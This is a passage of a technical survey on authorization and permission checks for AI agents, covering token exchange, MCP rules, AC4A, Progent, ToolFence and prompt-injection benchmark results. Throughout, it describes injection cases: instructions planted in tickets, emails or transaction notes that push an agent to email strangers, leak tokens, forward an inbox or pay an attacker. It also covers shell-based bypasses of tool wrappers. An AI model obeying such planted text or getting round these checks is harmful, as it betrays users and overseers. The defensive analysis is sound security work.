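| aud (audience) | The mail tool |
| scope | mail.send |
| exp (expiry) | Ten minutes after issue |

The exchange doesn't enforce the subset rule. It can produce a narrower token, but Silverlock notes that the server's policy determines what the server issues. If the software leaves out the second token in step 3, the server may issue a token that names only Ana, which the standard calls impersonation. The log then doesn't show whether Ana or the agent acted, as with the borrowed login.

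A sub-agent needs another token exchange. The new token names the sub-agent as the current actor and nests the main agent in the same claim as an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are listed for information only, and the mail tool must base its decision on the user and the current actor. An investigator can therefore use the token to reconstruct the chain, but the mail tool can't use it to refuse a call because of an earlier actor.

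A scope such as mail.send is also coarse. RFC 9396, the standard for Rich Authorization Requests, lets the software send a structured description of the access it is requesting. For this job, the description could specify one message to the address on the customer's record. The authorization server can show Ana the description and put the approved version in the token, and the mail tool can check the call against that version. The mail service's operator has to define the fields first, so the description can limit the recipient only if the service has a field for it.

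With the two standards combined, the mail tool can check who asked, which agent is acting, where the message may go and when the permission ends. Neither standard can express that the job is to answer a question about refunds, or that the agent finished it two minutes ago. A token also can't show whether the model sent this message because of Ana's request or because of something the customer wrote. A designer could easily add a field for the purpose of the job, but the mail server couldn't check a call against it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the unsolved part lies outside the token's format, in connecting a request in ordinary language, a series of decisions by a model and a final action in a form that a service can enforce.

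### What MCP and the IETF draft require

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026, revision of 28 July) makes authorization optional. A tool server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its local environment instead of following the specification's authorization rules.

When a server uses HTTP and supports authorization, the rules follow OAuth 2.1. The agent's software must name the server when it requests a token and send the token with every HTTP request. The server must confirm that the token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. Without that check, a dishonest ticket server could take the token from Ana's agent and present it to the mail server.

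MCP's procedure for obtaining more access partly works against least privilege. If a token lacks a permission, the server refuses the call and lists the permissions the operation needs. The software should then request those along with all the ones it requested earlier. If one job needs only to read tickets and the next needs to edit one, the second token covers both, and any later reading job that reuses it can also edit. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, presents this accumulation as useful for long-running work. Silverlock would allow such a request only within the limit fixed at the start of the task. He also notes that MCP's authorization rules contain no policy for individual tools or their arguments, so the orchestrator or the tool server has to supply one.

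According to Tabata, the July revision adds no fundamentally new authorization concepts. Its changes mostly reduce confusion between authorization servers. For example, the agent's software must now check which server sent a response whenever the response identifies one, and it may not reuse one server's client credentials with another.

The IETF draft is broader and more demanding. Its main requirements are:

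- Each agent has exactly one identifier, and its credentials carry an expiry time and a cryptographic link to that identifier.
- The language model has no access to the agent's credentials or to those for its tools.
- Audit logs record the agent, the user if there is one, the resource, the action, the decision and the time, in a form that reveals tampering.
- A click on an approval button in the agent's own interface does not count as authorization until the authorization server issues a matching grant.

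The last requirement matters because the mail server can't verify what happened in Ana's chat window. If the orchestrator only reports that Ana approved the email, a faulty orchestrator could report an approval she never gave.

These requirements don't yet bind anyone. Employees of companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI wrote the July version, which was informational. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims, which the group is still developing and which is not a finished standard. The July version excluded the step that produces *T* and assumed that a planning process had already turned the user's request into a list of permissions.

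In another IETF draft, *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing tokens suit a single organisation and a few handovers, but can't adequately express or verify authority that agents repeatedly pass to one another across company boundaries.

### Keeping credentials short-lived and away from the model

A service account's key may stay valid for months, and copies may remain in logs and configuration files, where a thief can find them long after the job ends. Silverlock recommends that a credential last only as long as its task, often minutes for an agent. Kasselman and colleagues add that short-lived credentials reduce the need for explicit revocation, because a stolen one soon expires.

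The right lifetime for a token is hard to choose. Surapani and colleagues observe that a token can outlive a task that finished early, or expire halfway through a long one. Users who are repeatedly asked for approval start to click without reading or grant broad permission to avoid the next prompt.

A credential broker keeps secrets out of the model's context. The model outputs only the name of the mail tool, the address and the message. The broker holds the long-lived secrets and issues a short-lived token, which the orchestrator attaches after the model has produced its output. A customer who writes "include your access token in the reply" can't get the token, because it was never in the context. The agent's software needs an initial credential to start this process. Surapani and colleagues recommend that this credential prove only which software is running, and that the broker grant permission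 to act separately, after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call.

The company can also tie a token to a cryptographic key that the orchestrator holds, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. DPoP, one standard for this, requires the orchestrator to sign a new proof with the key for every request. The proof covers the request's web address and type but not its body, so software between the orchestrator and the mail tool could alter the body without invalidating the proof.

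None of this prevents prompt injection, since the broker supplies a token for any email that *E* permits, including one that the agent tries to send because of instructions in the customer's text.

When something goes wrong, the company also needs to be able to stop the agent and revoke its authority, which OpenAI warns are separate operations. Suppose an administrator halts the agent's loop at 10:02, after it has given a sub-agent on another machine a mail token that expires at 10:10. The sub-agent can keep sending mail for eight minutes. If the administrator instead revokes the token without stopping the agent, any script that is already running continues, and so does any work that uses other credentials.

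Revocation can also take time to reach the services. Many OAuth tokens carry a signature that the mail tool can verify by itself. This is fast, but it doesn't show whether the authorization server has withdrawn the token. Checking each token with the authorization server does, but requires an extra request. Kasselman and colleagues also describe notifications sent to services when a session has ended or a risk has risen. A service that receives one must stop using the old token and any earlier decision it has stored. For a compromised agent, OpenAI advises blocking new tokens, ending the agent's tasks and sessions, and then verifying that the work it delegated has stopped too.

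### Treating each task as the principal

These designs differ on what counts as one agent. Kasselman and colleagues give an identifier to each piece of running software. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an IETF draft from an Anthropic employee, covers platforms that host many agents for one customer and gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. Silverlock treats a single run of a single task as the agent, so tomorrow's run of the same software for the same purpose would be a new principal with new credentials.

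In one design, someone first approves a template for a type of task, such as answering a customer's question about a ticket. When a user, Ana, submits a request, the system computes the intersection of rights for that run and issues a token that means, in effect, "agent X, acting for Ana, to do task T". The token expires no later than the task. Renewing it can't add rights or extend the task's maximum lifetime, and Ana can't widen it by giving approval. If the task needs more rights, the system has to start a new task in a separate environment. The system can also reduce rights during the run, for instance after the agent reads protected data.

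This is a vendor's proposal, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network and computing platform on which such a design would run. Silverlock presents it as a reference architecture and reports no tests of it. The parts that use existing standards, mainly token exchange and key-bound tokens, are the easiest to build. The rest has costs that he largely acknowledges:

- Staff have to write and maintain a template for every type of task.
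- The orchestrator and the network controls depend on the same record of each task's rights, so a failure in that record has to block the work.
- When rights shrink, the system holds back the protected data until every control has confirmed the change, and a single missing confirmation blocks the response.
- Coarse rules will refuse some harmless actions along with harmful ones.

Silverlock is also doubtful about shared agents. The intersection rule assumes one user per task. Suppose Ana and Ben, a colleague in finance, use the same agent in a team channel. The agent reads a finance file to answer Ben's question about a refund budget, and Ana then asks a question that the file would help answer. The agent's context already contains data that she isn't allowed to read. Using that data to answer her would bypass her permissions, and so would storing Ben's answer and reusing it for her.

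The company can't rely on the model to keep the two apart. Silverlock cites CI-Work, a benchmark that simulates office tasks, in which the rates of privacy violations ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. He suggests labelling every item in the context with the permissions the agent used to obtain it, and comparing the labels with the rights of whoever is asking. He knows of no widely deployed system that does this from retrieval to the final answer. Until one exists, the company can run a separate task for each person, which loses the shared conversation, or limit the agent to rights that Ana and Ben both have. Under the second option, Ben could no longer ask it about his own finance files.

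## Checking a single tool call

Ana's effective rights, computed at the start of a task, limit the agent only if code checks every tool call against them. That code must turn the model's text into a specific request, work out which permissions the request needs, and refuse it if any are missing.

### From text to a decision

Suppose the model's first output for Ana's request is a call to the ticket-reading tool with the number 4127. The orchestrator can check it in six steps:

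1. Parse the text against the tool's schema, which is the formal description of its fields. Reject a call that names an unknown tool or has missing or extra fields.
2. Fill in the fields that the model may not choose, such as Ana's identity.
3. Validate the arguments that the model did choose.
4. Compute the permissions that this call needs, in this case permission to read ticket 4127.
5. Compare them with the permissions granted for the task.
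6. If the grants cover the need, run exactly the call that passed the check. If not, block it and return an error to the model in place of the tool's result.

Designers can easily get the identity field wrong. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on an airline's customer-service agent. Before the agent cancels a ticket, their check confirms that the user owns it (`user_id == ticket.user`). For this comparison, they added a user ID field to the cancellation tool, which the model fills in. The check catches honest mistakes, but a customer who knows another passenger's ID might talk the model into entering it, and the check would then pass. If the orchestrator copies the ID from the customer's login, nothing in the conversation can change it.

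For the other arguments, Surapani and colleagues recommend checking the type and range and converting each value to a standard form. Without that conversion, the check and the tool may interpret the same value differently. For example, the path `support/../finance/budget.xlsx` starts in a folder that Ana may read but leads to a file in one that she may not. They also recommend that validation distinguish between the operations a broad tool combines. For a mail tool, it should distinguish drafting a message from sending it, and an address the user approved from one the model inferred.

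The model receives the error message in the next round, so the message should include the reason for the refusal. "Refused: this address is not on the customer's record" may lead to a corrected call, whereas "refused" alone doesn't show the model what to correct. The message also becomes part of the context, so it should not contain anything Ana is not allowed to read, such as the title of an HR file.

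### AC4A: permissions attached to resources

Computing and comparing permissions requires a precise way to write them down. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, propose a framework that attaches permissions to resources, such as one month of a calendar, so a single grant applies to every tool that can reach that month. (Progent, another system, attaches its rules to each tool's arguments.)

Each application arranges its types of resource in a tree. In a calendar, a year contains months and a month contains days, so permission for a year covers every day in it. A path through the tree with values filled in, such as Year(2026)::Month(June), stands for a set of resources. A question mark stands for any value, so Year(?)::Month(January) means every January. A permission combines a path with an action. Each application defines its own actions, usually read, write and create. The create action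 lets an agent add an event but not change or delete existing ones.

The application's developer also writes two functions. The permission function takes the name of an operation and its actual arguments, and returns the permissions that are sufficient for that call. The resource-difference function takes something the call needs and something the agent has, and returns the part of the need that is still missing:

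difference(*Need*, *Have*) → *Remaining*

AC4A runs the comparison separately for each action, so read permission never counts towards a write. Let *N* be the need for one action and *h*<sub>1</sub>, …, *h<sub>m</sub>* the agent's grants for that action. The algorithm starts with *R*<sub>0</sub> = {*N*} and applies each grant in turn to everything that remains:

*R<sub>k</sub>* = ⋃ { difference(*n*, *h<sub>k</sub>*) : *n* ∈ *R*<sub>*k*−1</sub> }

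It allows the call only if nothing remains for any action.

Suppose Ana asks for a summary of the complaints in tickets 4100 to 4199. She has permission to read tickets 4100–4149 and 4150–4180.

| Grant applied | Tickets still missing |
|---|---|
| None yet | 4100–4199 |
| 4100–4149 | 4150–4199 |
| 4150–4180 | 4181–4199 |

Nineteen tickets, 4181–4199, remain uncovered, so AC4A refuses the whole call even though the grants cover the other 81. If the error lists the missing range, the agent can request 4100–4180 instead and tell Ana which tickets it couldn't access. Applying the grants in the opposite order gives the same result. The first subtraction then leaves two pieces, 4100–4149 and 4181–4199, and the second removes the lower one. The function has to return a set because a single subtraction can leave more than one piece.

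The check is sound if it never allows access that the grants don't cover. Sharma and Grossman state that this holds as long as the difference function never returns anything outside the original need. That condition is too weak. A function that always returned the empty set would meet it, and anyone with permission to read one ticket could then read them all. What soundness requires is that the function never drops a resource that the grant leaves uncovered:

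*Need* ∖ *Have* ⊆ *Remaining*

A permission function can safely round up the permission a call needs, because the agent then has to hold more permission. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a call reads a calendar from 1 January to 15 February, and the function may require permission for both full months. Sharma and Grossman also suggest that a function may round up what a grant covers and remain sound, but rounding Ana's grant from 4150–4180 up to 4150–4199 would open the 19 tickets she has no right to.

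The order of the grants can matter when the difference function is cautious but imprecise. Suppose the second grant ran to 4199, so that the two grants together covered the whole range, and the function subtracted a grant only if it covered the start of the range. If AC4A processes 4100–4149 first, each grant removes its part and AC4A allows the call. If it processes 4150–4199 first, that grant removes nothing, the other grant removes only 4100–4149, and AC4A refuses the call because 4150–4199 is left over. The refusal exposes no data, but Ana would find that the same permissions work on one day and not on another. Exact subtraction would avoid this, as would repeating the loop until a full pass removes nothing.

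AC4A cannot verify the permission function. If the function says a call needs access only to January when the call also reads February, AC4A enforces the wrong requirement. Such errors are easy to make. Sharma and Grossman's sample calendar function infers the action from words in the operation's name. It returns "create" for names containing words like "add", "write" for names containing words like "edit", and "read" for everything else. It would therefore require only read permission for an operation called `delete_event`.

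When AC4A refuses a call, the agent responds in one of four ways, depending on its standing instructions. The first three are to ask the user for the permission, look for a way around the restriction, or have a language model infer the missing permission and present it for approval. In the fourth, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, the system grants whatever permission the model infers. They acknowledge that this provides no security beyond a log.

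The researchers demonstrated the AC4A framework on a task that involved an Outlook calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June 2026, the agent could list free days that month, but AC4A blocked a request for July and an attempt to add an event on 29 June. The agent later needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the credit card. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests by hand. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but it does not measure how often AC4A stops attacks or refuses legitimate calls.

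Some ordinary rules, such as a limit of "purchases under $200", have no natural place in a tree of resources, so the developer has to create a special node for them. Permissions also last until someone removes them. Because a parent covers its children, a new type of resource added under an existing node becomes available to every agent that already has permission for the parent. If the ticket system later stored card details under each ticket, Ana's agent could read them without anyone having decided to allow it.

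### Deciding on a separate server

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) moves the decision to a separate server, whereas AC4A runs beside the agent. A small client, which takes about ten lines of code to add, intercepts each tool call and sends it to the server with its context. The server evaluates attributes of the agent, the tool, the arguments, the target address and the session's history. It can apply written rules, query a language model or hold the call for a person to review. The client then carries out the decision.

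A company can manage many agents under one policy this way, and an administrator can change a rule without editing any agent's code. But the agent's software supplies the identity, role and trust level that the rules refer to, so a compromised agent could claim a role it doesn't have unless the server verifies the role independently. The client also has to refuse calls when it can't reach the server, or an attacker could disable the check by cutting the connection.

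Luo and colleagues compare AgentGuard's features with those of ten other systems, but report no tests. There are no published figures for how many attacks it stops, how often it refuses legitimate calls or how much delay the extra network trip adds.

### Fixed rules against a model's judgment

A symbolic check applies fixed rules, as AC4A does. The alternative is to have another language model judge whether to allow the proposed call. Symbolic checks are more predictable, but a model can handle requests that no rule covers.

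Hong and colleagues examined 126 security and safety requirements from three benchmarks and classified 93 of them (74%) as enforceable by symbolic checks, which are written in fixed code. All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, mostly comparing a call's arguments with a database. They then ran agents with and without the checks, including the full policy in the agents' instructions in both cases.

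| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records with hostile users, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

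With the checks on, no run could break these rules, because the code rejects every call that would. The checks also didn't reduce the agents' success. The gains in success were statistically significant for the in-car assistant and the medical agent, but not for the airline agent. After reading the logs, Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because a blocked call prevents the agent from finishing with a wrong result, and the error message often leads it to a permitted alternative.

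There are reasons to be cautious about the 74% figure. Few benchmarks state rules precisely enough to test, so a language model wrote the medical policy, and the researchers judged by hand which rules were enforceable. Newer models may also break fewer rules, as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests.

The requirements that fixed code could not enforce were about tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably tell what counts as asking. A developer could substitute a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation", but it would refuse customers who phrase the request normally.

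*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares the approaches more directly by giving the same structured facts about 20 tool-use scenarios to a logic program, a hand-written scoring system and a language model. With complete instructions, all three classified every scenario correctly. When the researchers removed the explicit rules from the model's prompt but kept the facts, its accuracy fell to 75%, with four scenarios wrongly refused and one wrongly allowed. The researchers wrote the scenarios and rules together, so the perfect scores mainly show that the code matched the intended policy. The drop in accuracy is more informative because it suggests that a model judge also needs someone to write down the rules.

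The model in that experiment used about 2,700 input tokens and 600 output tokens per decision. The logic program's running time was negligible, and its main demand was the work of designing and testing the rules. A system labeled "symbolic" can still rely on a model. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a way to compile written policies into verified checks on tool calls, gives VeriGuard as an example. VeriGuard verifies its policy code in advance but uses a language model at run time to match the agent's data to the policy's arguments. A mistake in the matching could make correct code check the wrong value.

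*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a model fills in five attributes of each call and a fixed list of rules determines whether to allow it. The attributes record whether the user wants an action at all, how clear the request is, how risky the action is, whether the tool serves the request and whether the request justifies the arguments. In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but a note in her transaction list contains an instruction to send the money to Eve. For the transfer to Eve, the model marks the tool as suitable but the arguments as unjustified, and a rule blocks the call. The agent then retries with Bob's account and succeeds. A rule that simply allowed transfers would have permitted both calls.

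Ma and colleagues report that their method's decisions were 31% more consistent than those of a model that judges calls directly. None of the 7,545 attacks they tested led to a malicious tool call. They argue that an attacker must manipulate every attribute that an allowing rule depends on. In their example, however, the attacker would need to change only one, because the transfer to Eve already had acceptable values for the rest. The model that fills in the attributes also receives the results of earlier tool calls, including Eve's note. The attacks came from templates in AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection, so they were not designed to change that one value.

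### Shells and browsers

These checks work only if a call passes through them and has named arguments. Neither condition holds for shell tools, which run whatever command the model outputs. Suppose a developer at Ana's company has an agent with a shell. A one-line command can send a request directly to the ticket service, bypassing the ticket tool and its wrapper. If the agent's machine holds a valid credential, the service will probably accept the request. Searching the command's text for the service's address doesn't reliably prevent this, since a script can assemble the address while it runs. The company needs a control that the shell can't bypass, such as a ticket service that accepts only requests from the approved gateway, or a sandbox that blocks the connection.

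Narrower tools reduce rule violations even without a check. In Hong and colleagues' medical tests, an agent that built its own web requests with two general-purpose tools broke an enforceable rule in 39% of runs, compared with 23% for a version with eight specific tools instead. With hostile users, the rates were 78% with the general tools and 62% with the specific ones. However, the agent's success rate was also lower with the specific tools, at 59% compared with 64%.

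Browser and computer-use agents need a different check, because a click at a screen position has no argument that names a ticket or a customer. AC4A uses a configuration file for each web page to map elements of the page to resources and actions. For instance, the file for Outlook's calendar links the grid of events to read permission for the dates on display, and the Save button to write permission. Before the agent receives the page, AC4A puts a dark box over every mapped element that the agent's permissions don't allow.

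The result depends on the quality of the file. Some sites generate new element names on every visit, so the file has to identify elements by more stable features such as button labels. Anyone can write a file without the site's cooperation, as Sharma and Grossman did for Outlook, but a redesign of the page can make it obsolete. Errors in the file tend to allow access, because an element that matches nothing in it needs no permission and stays visible. This reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults. The design allows unmatched elements because most of a page consists of headings, logos and menus, but a new "Delete all" button would also be available until someone updated the file. Covering a button also doesn't disable a keyboard shortcut for the same function.

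Christodorescu and colleagues describe another approach, ceLLMate, which checks the HTTP messages that the browser sends to the site. The browser must send a request to delete an event whatever clicks and keystrokes the agent uses, so a rule can refer to that request. The site's developers must still describe what each message does, and ceLLMate can't hide information that a permitted page has already displayed.

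### Permitted calls with the wrong effect

A call can pass every step and still not be what the user wanted. Sharma and Grossman describe a user who grants write permission for a calendar date so that the agent can change one event. The agent can use the same permission to delete another event on that date. They accept that access control can't ensure the correct action, only that each action stays within the permissions.

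A check can catch more of these errors if it also restricts where an argument's value can come from. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, while an attacker's message elsewhere supplies a different account number. Both payments use the same tool and amount, so a check on those alone would allow either. ToolFence requires the recipient to come from the bill and caps the number of payments, so the agent can't repeat a correct one. A fixed monitor checks every call, and a language model reviews a proposal only when the task seems to need a permission that nobody foresaw.

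ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0% with the model Qwen3-max, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 2.0 percentage points. In a smaller timing test, runs took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as with no defence, and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL.

Controlling the source works well for a short value such as an account number, which the agent should copy unchanged. It works less well for the body of an email, which the model composes from many sources. Surapani and colleagues describe an email that passes every type check but contains customer data from a different task. The model can also misstate data that belongs to the right task. Ana's agent might read the correct refund terms and write to the correct customer, but promise 60 days where the document allows 30. The agent has every permission it needs for that call. Checking each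 call separately also would not detect several harmless calls that add up to a harmful one.

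## Writing the policy for a task and updating it

A check on a tool call can only apply the rules it has. For Ana's request, the rules must let the agent read ticket 4127, look up the refund terms and email one customer. A person or program has to write these rules within seconds of Ana submitting the request.

### Who writes the rules

Administrators and developers write rules when they install a tool or publish an add-on, before they know which tasks will follow, so they tend to allow whatever any task might need. *SkillScope* (2026) reports a survey of 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that equip an agent for a particular job. About 10% of them (6,590) had more privilege than the user's task required.

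A person can also write rules for each task. In the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers specified the permitted actions and resources for every task, and the model could not write or extend them. This works for an experiment, but Ana's company can't have a reviewer write a policy for every employee request. Ana could write the policies for her own requests, but she would need to know each tool's name and arguments.

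The remaining option is to derive the rules automatically from the request, usually with a language model. The timing matters. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), uses a prediction of what the task needs to set an upper limit on the agent's authority before any repository text or tool output is available, so an attacker who controls a file in the repository can't influence the limit. Sub-agents derive their own authority from this limit.

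### One policy for every task, or one for each

Suppose Ana's company writes a single policy for all support work. On Monday she asks the agent for a summary and an email, and on Tuesday for only a summary. The policy has to allow email because of Monday's request, so on Tuesday an instruction hidden in a ticket can still make the agent send one. General limits don't solve this. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a $500 spending cap doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user told it to pay $100.

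A separate policy for each task is tighter, but it can block legitimate work if it never changes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The only step predictable from the request alone is a search for that email. The items on the list are to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. A policy fixed at the start would block both steps.

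One of those recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent receives both the to-do list and this instruction as tool results, and following either requires permissions that the first policy didn't grant. A system that updates its policy has to grant the permissions needed for the to-do list and refuse those needed for the attack.

### How Progent applies and generates rules

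Progent, first published in April 2025 and revised in May 2026, keeps a policy for the current task and revises it as the agent works. AC4A attaches permissions to resources, but a Progent policy is a list of rules about tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, or match text against a pattern. When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks it as follows:

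1. Select the rules for that tool.
2. Test the forbid rules first. If the arguments meet the conditions of any of them, block the call.
3. Test the allow rules. If the arguments meet the conditions of any of them, run the call unchanged.
4. If no rule applies, block the call.

When Progent blocks a tool call, it can end the run, ask the user or return an error message. By default, it returns a message with the reason and the original request so that the agent can try another way.

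A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, but no language model takes part in the check itself. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so an attacker has no influence at this stage.

After a tool call, the model updates the policy in two steps. It first decides whether the policy might need to change, using the request, the tools and the call but not the result, so hostile text in the result can't affect this decision. If a change might be needed, the model also receives the result and writes a new policy. Hostile text can influence the new policy, so a separate program checks it before it takes effect.

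### Narrowing and expansion

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* permits. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if it permits nothing that *P* didn't:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other update is an expansion. An update that removes five permissions and adds one is still an expansion.

The program can't compare the two sets call by call, because a rule such as "any address at this company" covers more calls than anyone could list. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let Φ<sub>*P*</sub>(*v*) be true when the arguments *v* meet at least one allow rule in *P* and no forbid rule. For each tool, the solver tests whether this holds for every possible *v*:

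Φ<sub>*P*′</sub>(*v*) ⇒ Φ<sub>*P*</sub>(*v*)

If even one set of arguments passes the new policy and fails the old one, the update is an expansion.

Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions to an approver. The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or refuses everything. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same:

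*A*(*P*<sup>(0)</sup>) ⊇ *A*(*P*<sup>(1)</sup>) ⊇ *A*(*P*<sup>(2)</sup>) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

### An update for Ana's request

When Ana presses enter, the system doesn't yet have the customer's address. The model might write this first policy:

- Allow `read_ticket` when the number is 4127.
- Allow `search_articles` when the folder is "support".
- Allow `send_mail` when there is exactly one recipient.

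The ticket tool then returns the address on the customer's record, and the model proposes to replace the third rule with "allow `send_mail` when the only recipient is that address". The solver searches for an email that the new rule permits and the old one doesn't. It finds none, because every email to that address alone has exactly one recipient. The update narrows the policy, so Progent applies it without asking anyone.

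Suppose the customer's message also mentions an earlier complaint, ticket 4101, and the model proposes a rule that lets the agent read it. The new policy allows a call to `read_ticket` with 4101 and the old one rejects it, so this update is an expansion and Ana gets a request to approve it. She is allowed to open the ticket herself, but she has to decide whether this task needs it. The ticket may belong to the same customer, or the message may be an attempt to get someone else's details into the reply.

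The first policy could have left out email until the address was available. That would remove the period in which the agent can email anyone, but adding the mail rule would then expand the policy, and Ana would have to approve that expansion for every email task.

### What monotonic confinement does not promise

The property limits how a policy can change, but not how broad it is at the start. The first policy above permits an email to a stranger until the update arrives. If it had also allowed refunds, the agent could have issued one without any expansion. The property also doesn't protect against a harmful expansion that an approver accepts, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

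An update that narrows the policy can also do harm. Suppose the customer's message contains a second address, and the model writes that one into the mail rule. The new rule still permits only emails that the old rule permitted, so the solver accepts it. Progent will now block email to the right address and allow it to the wrong one. Hostile text could also lead the model to remove the mail rule, and the task would fail. The company can prevent the first problem by taking the recipient from the customer's record instead of letting the model choose it.

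Rules that apply to every task need similar care. A company can give Progent a general policy, which the system evaluates before the task's own. If the general policy explicitly allows or forbids a call, that decision stands, so the task policy can neither permit what the company has forbidden nor restrict what it has allowed. For example, if the general policy lets agents search all support articles, no policy for Ana's task can limit the search to the refund terms. Shi and colleagues write the guarantee as *A*(*P*<sub>generic</sub>, *P*) ⊆ *A*(*P*<sub>generic</sub>), meaning that adding a task policy never allows more calls. This is too strong, because the task policy can permit calls that the general policy doesn't mention.

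### Tests on AgentDojo and ASB

AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) count 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and 629 versions with an attacker's text planted in the data that tools return. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. Both benchmarks measure the attack success rate and utility, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes.

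Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both to run the agent and to write the policies. To simulate a careless user, they set the approver to accept every expansion. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both benchmarks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by hand reduced the rate on ASB to 0%.

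The AgentDojo result depends partly on the set-up. A general policy allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task. The researchers also left out two travel attacks meant to make the agent prefer one legitimate hotel over another, because tool permissions can't prevent that.

They then repeated the AgentDojo test with different approvers:

| Setting | Treatment of expansions | Attack success rate |
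|---|---|---|
| No Progent | – | 39.9% |
| First policy only | No updates of any kind | 2.5% |
| Refuse all | Narrowings apply, expansions don't | Below 1.0% |
| Accept all | Every update applies | 1.0% |
| Manual review | A person checks the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first policy, which the model writes before it reads any outside text. Updating the policy reduced attacks a little further and let the agent complete more tasks than a fixed policy did.

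The headline figures are weak evidence about monotonic confinement, because it has no effect when the approver accepts everything. They mainly measure how well GPT-4o wrote rules and how rarely hostile text led it to propose harmful ones. Three attacks designed to manipulate the updates raised the attack success rate only slightly. Models differ in this ability, but the rate stayed below 5% with every policy-writing model the researchers tried.

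The 0% for manual review depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any attempt to add a malicious address. They didn't test how often real users meet that standard.

Newer models depend less on defences such as Progent. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had an attack success rate of 6.8% on AgentDojo without any defence and 0.5% with Progent.

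### Permissions that no attack happened to use

An attack success rate covers only the calls that the agent proposed during a test. A policy could allow a harmful payment and still score perfectly if no attack led the agent to propose it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a defence on calls that the agent never made. It uses 10,471 tests generated from AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Each test pairs a possible call at a certain point in a task with a label for whether the task needs that call.

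They weight each unneeded call by the harm it could do. The weight *w* is 1 for a read that affects only the user, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible one that affects others or moves money. The leakage of a defence is then:

leakage = (sum of *w* over unneeded calls it allows) / (sum of *w* over all unneeded calls)

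Suppose a test of Ana's policy includes three unneeded calls: reading another ticket (1), issuing a refund (27) and emailing a stranger (27). A policy that blocks the first two but allows emails to any recipient has a leakage of 27/55, or 49%. A policy that refused every call would have zero leakage, so the researchers also report the share of necessary calls that each policy allows.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which should rise from 1,100 to 1,200. The researchers tested each defence on the correct update and on three wrong amounts: 12,000 (entered as text), 0 and 0.01.

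| Defence | Model that writes the rules or judges the call | Correct amount | Wrong amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 | Allowed | All allowed |
| AC4A | Sonnet 5 | Allowed | All allowed |
| AC4A | Haiku 4.5 | Refused | All refused |
| CaMeL | Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 | Refused | All refused |
| Permission Assistant | Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 | Allowed | All refused |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | Sonnet 5 | Allowed | Refused 0 and 0.01; the agent never proposed 12,000 |

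A Progent rule that fixed the payment's number but left the amount open would produce this result. Permission Assistant and Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, both use a model to judge each call, and did better here than the written rules. One task is not enough to conclude that they are better in general. AgentDojo's own checks also confirm only 27% of the labels in the full set of tests, and the rest depend on how the researchers constructed them.

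Across all the tasks, leakage didn't track the other measures. Two of the defences differed by less than 0.009 in leakage but by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks they completed.

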